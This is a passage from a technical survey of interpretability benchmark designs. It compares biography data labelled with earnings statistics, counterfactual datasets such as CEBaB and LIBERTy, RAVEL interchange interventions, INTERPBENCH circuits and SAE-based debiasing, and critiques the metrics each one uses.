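The most direct improvement is to replace the computed label with the model's answer. A researcher could add the salary question to each biography, record Llama's probability of "yes", and cluster these probabilities into behaviour classes. This would combine the biographies' known factors with a real behaviour, as in the refusal case study.

The researcher would no longer know in advance that gender and tier are the causes, but could partly check this by editing the input. *CEBaB* (2022) describes the ideal procedure as changing one concept in the input without changing anything correlated with it, observing the model's predictions, and scoring explanation methods by how well they predict the effect. For gender, swapping names and pronouns comes fairly close. If the swap changes Llama's answers only for medium earners, the model behaves like the written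 rule. If it changes no answers, the explicit gender words don't affect them, and a method that returns a dimension for those words has found something irrelevant to the answers.

Checking tier is harder, for the reasons given above. A researcher could at least measure how much of the variation in Llama's answers gender and tier explain together. If they explain 80%, the two factors are a reasonable target for a two-dimensional method. The model is probably using other details in the biographies if they explain only 20%, and a low score against the two known factors would then not mean the method had failed. The new classes might also violate the method's assumptions, for example if Llama treats medium-earning women and low earners alike.

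### Changing the recovered dimension

To test whether the model acts on a factor, researchers can change its representation and see whether the answer changes. Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work, and their design makes it less simple than it sounds. Their bottleneck reads the language model's final layer, but nothing flows back from it, so changing $\hat z_1$ directly has no effect on the model's answer. The researcher has to find a change $\Delta$ to the activations that moves one learned dimension and not the other:

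$$\tau(g(x) + \Delta) = \tau(g(x)) + (\delta, 0)$$

Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token, and this equation imposes only two conditions on them, so a huge number of different changes satisfy it. Suppose the researcher changes the final activations at the token where the model is about to answer. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" then shift by about

$$(u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot \Delta$$

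where $u_{\text{yes}}$ and $u_{\text{no}}$ are the weights the model uses to score the two words. Two changes that look identical to the bottleneck can push the answer in opposite directions. A reasonable choice is the average difference between real biographies that differ mainly in $\hat z_1$, since this keeps the activations close to ones the model normally produces.

The researcher also needs a comparison with random changes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer incorrectly, then had it label factual statements true or false. They broke the model's activations into SAE features and ranked these by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-200 lists shared only 22 features, though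 that is more than the two or so expected by chance.

They then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing features that were high on both lists changed 13% of answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Removing the same number of features that were high only on the probe's list changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. On statements that played no part in the ranking, the figures were 12% for the shared features, 8.5% for the probe-only features and 1% for the random ones. The probe-only features therefore had some effect, but less than the shared ones. Without the random comparison, it would be hard to tell whether a 6% change was meaningful.

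#### When an intervention has no effect

A failed intervention doesn't prove that the model ignores the factor. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B. They show that a small push along a direction $v$ changes the probability of a concept's words by approximately

$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\text{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

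Here $Jv$ is the resulting change in the scores of all next tokens, $r$ marks the tokens that express the concept, and $p$ gives likelier tokens more weight. The first term measures how much the push affects the output. The second is small when the concept's words are very unlikely or almost certain, and the third measures whether the push favours those words over others. The effect fell by 84% when the first term was low and by 95% when the second was low. A poorly aligned push could make the concept's words less likely.

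All three terms depend on the prompt, so researchers should test the tier and gender dimensions on prompts that ask the salary question. The model is unlikely to output "yes" or "no" after a biography alone.

The second term is also a reason to measure the result in log-odds rather than probabilities. In the illustrative rule, changing a medium earner from a man to a woman lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.65 to 0.40, a shift of about 1.02 in log-odds. The same shift would lower a high earner's probability from 0.90 to 0.76 and a low earner's from 0.10 to 0.04. Measured in probabilities, gender would seem to matter most for medium earners, even though the shift in log-odds is the same for all three groups.

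Directions that are good for detecting a concept are not always the best for changing it. Shafran and Geva trained probes restricted to directions that the model's output was sensitive to. Depending on the model, this improved steering by 17% to 118%, while accuracy at detecting the concept fell by only 3%. Goyal and colleagues chose the size of their bottleneck by disentanglement, which does not measure whether the bottleneck's directions affect the answer. Restricting the bottleneck in a similar way might make its dimensions more useful for steering while lowering the benchmark score only slightly.

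### Decoys and random tiers

The decoy factor, a mention of a dog in a random half of the biographies, resembles one that Ravichander and colleagues used with strings of letters. Their models had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, but probes still detected it well above chance. Smaller models encoded it less strongly, perhaps because they had less room for irrelevant information. A model as large as Llama would very probably encode whether a biography mentions a dog.

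The sentence about the dog is irrelevant by construction if the labels are computed. If the labels are the model's own answers, the researcher first has to check this, because Llama might associate dogs with higher or lower incomes. Comparing the answers with and without the sentence would be enough. If they don't change, a method that returns a dog dimension has wrongly picked out something the model encodes but doesn't use in its answers.

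A method could learn which occupations share an earnings tier without finding anything about pay. Another control would address this. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a standard control for probes, in which researchers give words random labels to see how well a probe can do by memorising them. A builder could do the same with the 28 occupations by assigning them to three random tiers, recomputing the behaviour classes and training the method again.

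If the method also scored 0.86 on disentanglement with random tiers, its original score would show that it can sort occupations into any groups the labels require. If it scored much lower, the model's activations probably arrange occupations partly by pay, or by something correlated with pay, such as years of education. One random assignment might resemble the real tiers by chance, so the builder should repeat the test with several.

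## Other designs and what each one repairs

The biography benchmark includes no versions of its biographies with only one factor changed, its labels come from a written rule, and nobody knows how the language model uses gender or pay. Other designs fix some of these problems, but usually by giving up real text or a full-sized language model.

### Counterfactuals written by people

In 2022, *CEBaB* supplied the missing counterfactuals by paying crowdworkers to write them. The workers edited 2,299 OpenTable reviews of 1,084 restaurants, changing one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, if a review praised the lobster and the decor but complained about a rude waiter, a worker might change only the opinion of the lobster, from good to terrible. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled the concepts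 in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

In 99% of the edits, a majority of labellers agreed that the concept now had the intended value. Changing the food from bad to good raised the rating by 1.84 stars on average, while changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.72. Running a model on both versions of a review shows how much the concept affects the model's output.

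The researchers trained BERT to predict the star ratings, then tested whether explanation methods could estimate these effects. They included a crude baseline, which finds a different review with the same concepts as the rewritten one and compares the model's outputs for the two. The baseline did best overall, and only two of the six other methods reached the top result on any of the three error measures.

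The main weakness is that each rewritten review is a person's guess at what the reviewer would have written. Workers had to keep everything else the same, but a diner who hated the food might also have been harsher about the waiter. The reviews are also short and cover only four concepts, and the human work is expensive. The star ratings alone took more than 75,000 human judgements.

### Counterfactuals generated from a causal model

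*LIBERTy*, published in January 2026, is the successor to that dataset. Its researchers replaced the human editor with a structural causal model and a language model that writes the texts:

1. They draw a causal graph and write an equation for each concept.
2. A program draws a value for each concept, causes before effects, and adds random noise to each equation.
3. The program also picks a persona, such as a few facts about someone's hobbies and work, and a template that sets the structure of the text.
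4. GPT-4o writes the text from the concept values, persona and template, without seeing the causal graph. It always chooses its most likely next token, so the same inputs should give the same text.
5. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, keeps the noise, persona and template, and recalculates everything the concept affects. GPT-4o then writes the text again.

One of the three datasets consists of interviews with nurses. The equation for a nurse's department is

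$$D = \text{round}(0.5\,G + 0.4\,R + 0.4 + \varepsilon_D)$$

where $G$ is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man, $R$ is a code from 0 to 3 for race, and $\varepsilon_D$ is the noise. The departments run from 0 to 3, with 1 for intensive care and 2 for psychiatry. In one example, an African American nurse called James ($G = 1$, $R = 0$) works in psychiatry. Noise of 0.7 would produce this, since the sum is 1.6, which rounds to 2. If James becomes a woman and the noise stays the same, the sum is 1.1, and the nurse now works in intensive care. In the biographies, the builder had no principled way to decide whether changing someone's gender should also change their job. Here the equations decide.

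The persona and template are included because GPT-4o would otherwise write nearly the same generic story every time. Some templates come from real texts, including 1,310 posts on a medical forum and 342 personal statements.

| Dataset | Text | What a model has to predict | Pairs of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Forum post about symptoms | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
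| CV screening | Applicant's personal statement | One of three levels of quality | 998 |

The researchers call these counterfactuals "silver" rather than "gold" because the texts are synthetic and the process that generated them is invented. The counterfactuals are exact for that process, since everything stays fixed except the changed concept and its effects.

GPT-4o also doesn't always follow its instructions. People who checked a sample found 94.2% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 84.7% in the CV dataset. A model can't react to a concept that the text doesn't express, so some of the measured effects in that dataset may be too small.

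#### Individual effects and their order

Both datasets score explanations against the individual causal concept effect, which is the change in a model's output when one concept changes in one text. If $f(x)$ is the model's list of class probabilities for a text $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the counterfactual, the effect is

$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

Suppose a model gives James's interview probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for no violence, verbal violence and physical violence, and gives the counterfactual with the gender changed 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The effect of changing gender is then $(+0.1, +0.4, -0.5)$. The error distance measures how far an explanation's estimate is from this effect, with 0 being perfect.

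Some explanation methods give importance scores in arbitrary units, which makes the error distance unsuitable. *LIBERTy* therefore adds order-faithfulness, which asks whether a method correctly ranks the effects of two changes to the same text. Suppose that changing James's age has an effect of $(0, +0.1, -0.1)$. The table compares the true effects with a method's estimates:

| | No violence | Verbal | Physical |
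|---|---|---|---|
| True effect of gender minus age | +0.10 | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Estimated effect of gender minus age | −0.05 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Same sign? | No | Yes | Yes |

The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. Choosing signs at random would give about 0.5.

#### Which explanations did best

The researchers tested explanations of five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the datasets, and prompted Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o without any further training. The table gives averages over the models and datasets:

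| Explanation method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Counterfactuals written by Gemini | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from activations (disease dataset and fine-tuned models only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Matching resembles the crude baseline from the restaurant reviews. It looks for existing texts that have the new concept value but are otherwise similar, then compares the model's outputs. The best version explained DeBERTa much better (order-faithfulness of 0.88) than GPT-4o (0.70), probably in part because it measures similarity with another DeBERTa model trained for the same task.

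Gemini's poor result is surprising, because earlier work had found that counterfactuals written by a language model gave the best explanations on the restaurant reviews. The researchers suggest that they did well there because a language model edits a short review much as a person would, and people had written the reference answers. In the new datasets, the correct edit depends on an invented causal model that Gemini isn't given, in which making James a woman should also move the nurse to intensive care. Despite the low score, such edits may still be the better choice for someone who wants to know how a model responds to gender alone.

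#### How strongly the models react

The same pairs of texts show how strongly each concept affects each model's output. For each pair, the researchers add up the sizes of the changes across classes, so the gender change in James's interview would count as 1.0. They then average these sums over texts. The first row below gives the effects that the causal model builds into the true labels.

| | Violence: gender | Violence: race | Violence: department | CV: gender | CV: race | CV: education |
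|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in effect | 1.27 | 0.48 | 1.23 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Qwen-2.5 (fine-tuned) | 1.31 | 0.69 | 1.31 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa-v3 (fine-tuned) | 1.19 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| T5 (fine-tuned) | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

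The fine-tuned models roughly track the built-in effects. Qwen comes closest overall, although it classified only 49% of the CVs correctly.

The researchers also conclude that proprietary models react much less to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-4o is the only proprietary model they tested, and its reaction to gender in the CVs (0.21) is about as small as its reaction to certificates (0.23), which aren't demographic. In the violence dataset, GPT-4o reacts more strongly to race than the built-in effect would require. Llama, an open-weight model, reacts weakly to everything in that dataset.

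GPT-4o's apparent reaction to race may be a reaction to department, because the causal model makes department depend on race and GPT-4o responds strongly to department. The measured effect of a concept includes the effects of everything the concept changes further down the causal graph. A benchmark builder who wants only the direct effect of race can hold department fixed when generating the counterfactual.

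In these tests, the explanation method is given the concept that changed, whereas in the biography benchmark it has to find the factors itself. A builder could also use the text pairs to test whether a method finds the factors, by checking whether changing a concept with no downstream effects moves only one learned dimension.

### Swapping facts inside a model

Changing the text shows how a model responds to a concept, but not where the model stores it. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested where models store facts they have already learned. Its dataset covers 3,552 cities, 928 Nobel laureates, 986 verbs, 563 physical objects and 799 occupations. Each entity has at least four attributes, such as a city's country, language and continent.

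The test is an interchange intervention on the model's activations. Suppose a method identifies a feature as encoding a city's continent. The researcher gives the model a prompt about which continent Paris is in, but replaces that feature's value with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. If the method is right, the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". The researcher then makes the same replacement in a prompt about the language people speak in Paris, where the answer should still be "French".

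The Cause score is the share of prompts in which the target attribute changes as intended, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same. The final score is their average. Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, usually on prompts that the model answered correctly without any intervention.

| Method | What it learns from | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
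|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing all activations at one position | Nothing | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Text, plus labels to select features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | Correct answers after a swap | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task version of the same search | The same, plus answers that should not change | 60.1% | 65.6% |

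Distributed alignment search trains a set of directions so that swapping activations along them changes the answer as intended. The multi-task version also penalises changes to other attributes. This version clearly scores highest, but its training objective closely matches the scoring metric.

An intervention that changed nothing would average at least 50%, because it would score 100% on Iso by leaving every other attribute intact and at least 0% on Cause. By this standard, the SAE did slightly worse than doing nothing. Imperfect reconstruction may have lowered its score, since replacing activations with an SAE's approximation can itself damage an answer. The SAEs were also fairly small, with 16,384 features.

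We know the correct answers to the prompts but not how the model stores the facts. No method cleanly separated a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods did poorly on the same pairs, so the model probably links them. But they all used a single token position, and a better separation might exist elsewhere. Huang and colleagues recommend rerunning the test on each new model, which is sensible because Llama 2 is old.

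This design could test whether a language model uses earnings information to answer questions. The dataset already includes occupations, with attributes such as duties and industry, so a benchmark builder could add official earnings. Replacing a nurse's earnings feature with a lawyer's should change the answer to a question about salary without changing the answer to one about duties.

### Networks that contain a known circuit

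A successful swap shows that some activations affect the answer, but there is still no complete mechanism to compare the result with. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) supply one in *INTERPBENCH* by training small networks to contain a known circuit, meaning the set of parts that carry out a task. They call these networks "semi-synthetic", but they partly design the network rather than the text and labels.

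Most of the networks start as a short program for a simple task. A tool called Tracr turns the program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. The result follows the program exactly, but most of its weights are zero, which is very unlike a normal network. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a second, more ordinary network to imitate it:

1. They assign each step of the program to a part of the new network.
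2. They run both networks on one input, but give one step the value it would have for another input. If the answers differ, training penalises the new network.
3. They make similar swaps in parts of the new network that have no assigned step. Here, training penalises any change that makes the answer wrong.

Earlier methods lacked the third step, so unassigned parts could interfere. Suppose the task is to compute $3x + 2$. One part does this correctly, while of two unassigned parts, one adds $x$ and the other subtracts it. The network always gives the right answer and passes the swap test in step 2. But changing either unassigned part alone would change the answer, so the supposed circuit is incomplete.

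Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare programs that search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts of the network it can mask ($p \approx 0.0004$). An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits found by hand, had not shown a significant difference between the two. Edge attribution patching, which estimates effects from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a more careful version did not differ significantly from ACDC.

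The training may have made some of these methods look worse than they are. The networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every swap test, and this would hurt methods that rely on gradients. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct. When they set parts to zero instead of swapping their values, some parts outside the circuit affected the answer, although many researchers consider setting parts to zero unreliable.

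The collection has since grown to 86 networks, but they are still tiny and each performs only one task, so they have too few features for a meaningful test of SAEs. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks won't work on large ones. This argument is reasonable for most methods, but less convincing for gradient-based ones.

For the salary example, a builder could write one program that computes gender and earnings tier as separate steps and combines them into an answer, and a second that computes both but ignores gender. Testing a method on networks trained on the two programs would show whether it can distinguish a factor the network uses from one that is merely present. The inputs would have to be short strings of symbols, because networks this small couldn't process real biographies.

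### Making gender and occupation coincide

A builder can also leave the biographies unchanged and select which ones to train a model on. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, but gave it only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could learn to use gender instead of occupation. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

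The classifier used activations from Pythia-70M. To apply SHIFT, Marks and colleagues identified 67 features, most of them from SAEs, that strongly affected its answers. They inspected each by hand, judged 55 to be irrelevant to occupation, and switched those off.

| Classifier | Correct occupation | Answer matches gender | Correct occupation in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
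| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training on the same biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data, for comparison | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier mostly sorted people by gender. Switching off the features almost eliminated its reliance on gender, and further training brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues chose which features to remove without using the balanced labels.

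This design replaces the biography benchmark's most artificial part, the computed label, with occupation labels from the biographies themselves. The balanced test set shows that the classifier relies on gender. The test also has a practical measure of success, because a method that finds the gender features should make the classifier less biased.

But gender is unusually easy to recognise. Anyone inspecting a feature that responds to "she" knows at once what it means, whereas a feature related to earnings would be much harder to spot. The test also covers only one pair of occupations and one small model. Using other pairs would help, but the balanced test set needs enough people in the rarest group, which for nurses and professors is male nurses.

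SAEBench's automatic version of this test doesn't need a person to judge the features, but its score has proved unreliable. The original version is slower, though it may be more informative.

### Selecting text that contains a known relation

Each biography has one gender label and one tier label for the whole text, so the biographies can't test whether a method finds relations between concepts that appear at different points. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* by selecting real text with a predictable order. In American court decisions, for example, "APPEALS" often appears near the beginning and "AFFIRMED" near the end. The researchers collected legal documents with this pattern from the Pile, a large public text collection, along with text that lacked it. They made similar sets from emails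 and XML files.

Their method extends an SAE by learning how strongly each feature influences later ones. The strengths form a table $B$, where $B_{i,j}$ links features $i$ and $j$. They look for the pair of features that is most active where the two words should appear and inactive in the contrasting text. The score is

$$\frac{B_{i,j}}{\sigma(B)}$$

where $\sigma(B)$ is the standard deviation of all the entries. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE and used regression to estimate the links between its features.

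| Method | Legal text | XML | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE and regression | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Song and colleagues | 19.95 | 8.63 | 2.66 |

Part of this very large difference may come from how the score is calculated. The new method's training pushes most entries of $B$ towards zero, which shrinks the standard deviation and raises the score of any link that remains. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the entries have the same strength and the rest are zero. For small $q$, each nonzero link then scores about $1/\sqrt{q}$, so links score 20 when one entry in 400 is nonzero. The model had 3,072 features, so $B$ has about 9.4 million entries and nearly 24,000 links could share that score. The expected link's rank among all the links would be more informative.

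The relation is also one of word order, not cause, because "APPEALS" and the later "AFFIRMED" both follow from the standard form of a court decision. The test can therefore show whether a method detects a pattern known to be in the text, but not whether it has found a cause. A good control would be to repeat the test with the sentences shuffled, since a method that tracks order should then stop finding the link.

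### When external statistics are the better choice

Joining text to external statistics is still a good first choice for testing whether a method can separate factors inside a large model. It also takes little work, because once a corpus has occupation labels, the builder needs only one earnings figure for each of 28 occupations to label hundreds of thousands of biographies. Rewriting the biographies by hand would take far more work, and generated biographies would not be natural text.

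It is particularly useful for factors that texts rarely state, such as salary. The same approach would work for news stories labelled by country, with national income or life expectancy as the added factor. It works less well when the statistic varies widely within each category.

If the texts don't need to be real, generating sentences from a grammar, as Mueller and colleagues did, is even easier and keeps the factors independent. Neither approach shows whether a model acts on a factor. Testing that requires counterfactual texts or interventions on activations. A benchmark builder could first use the biographies to find out which methods separate gender from earnings tier, then run these more demanding tests on the few that do.

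| Design | What is real | What is known | What can still go wrong | Question it answers best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text joined to statistics (Goyal and colleagues) | Text and language model | Factors and labelling rule | The model may not use the factors | Can a method separate known factors in activations? |
| Human edits (*CEBaB*) | Original reviews | Which concept the editor changed | Edits are guesses, and they are expensive | How does a model respond to a simple change in real text? |
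| Generated counterfactuals (*LIBERTy*) | The tested models and some text outlines | The full process that generates the text | The causal model is invented, and the text may omit a concept | Does an explanation predict effects when concepts influence one another? |
| Swapped facts (Huang and colleagues) | Facts and language model | Correct answers before and after a swap | A low score may be due to the method or the model | Does a feature control one attribute and leave the others alone? |
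| Built-in circuits (Gupta and colleagues) | Little beyond ordinary-looking weights | The intended mechanism | Tiny networks with unusual gradients | Can a method find the true mechanism? |
| Coinciding labels (Marks and colleagues) | Text, labels and the classifier's bias | Gender and occupation | Gender is easy to recognise | Can a method help to remove an unwanted influence? |
| Selected text (Song and colleagues) | Text and language model | The order of certain words | Order is not cause, and the score favours sparse methods | Does a method notice relations between concepts across a text? |
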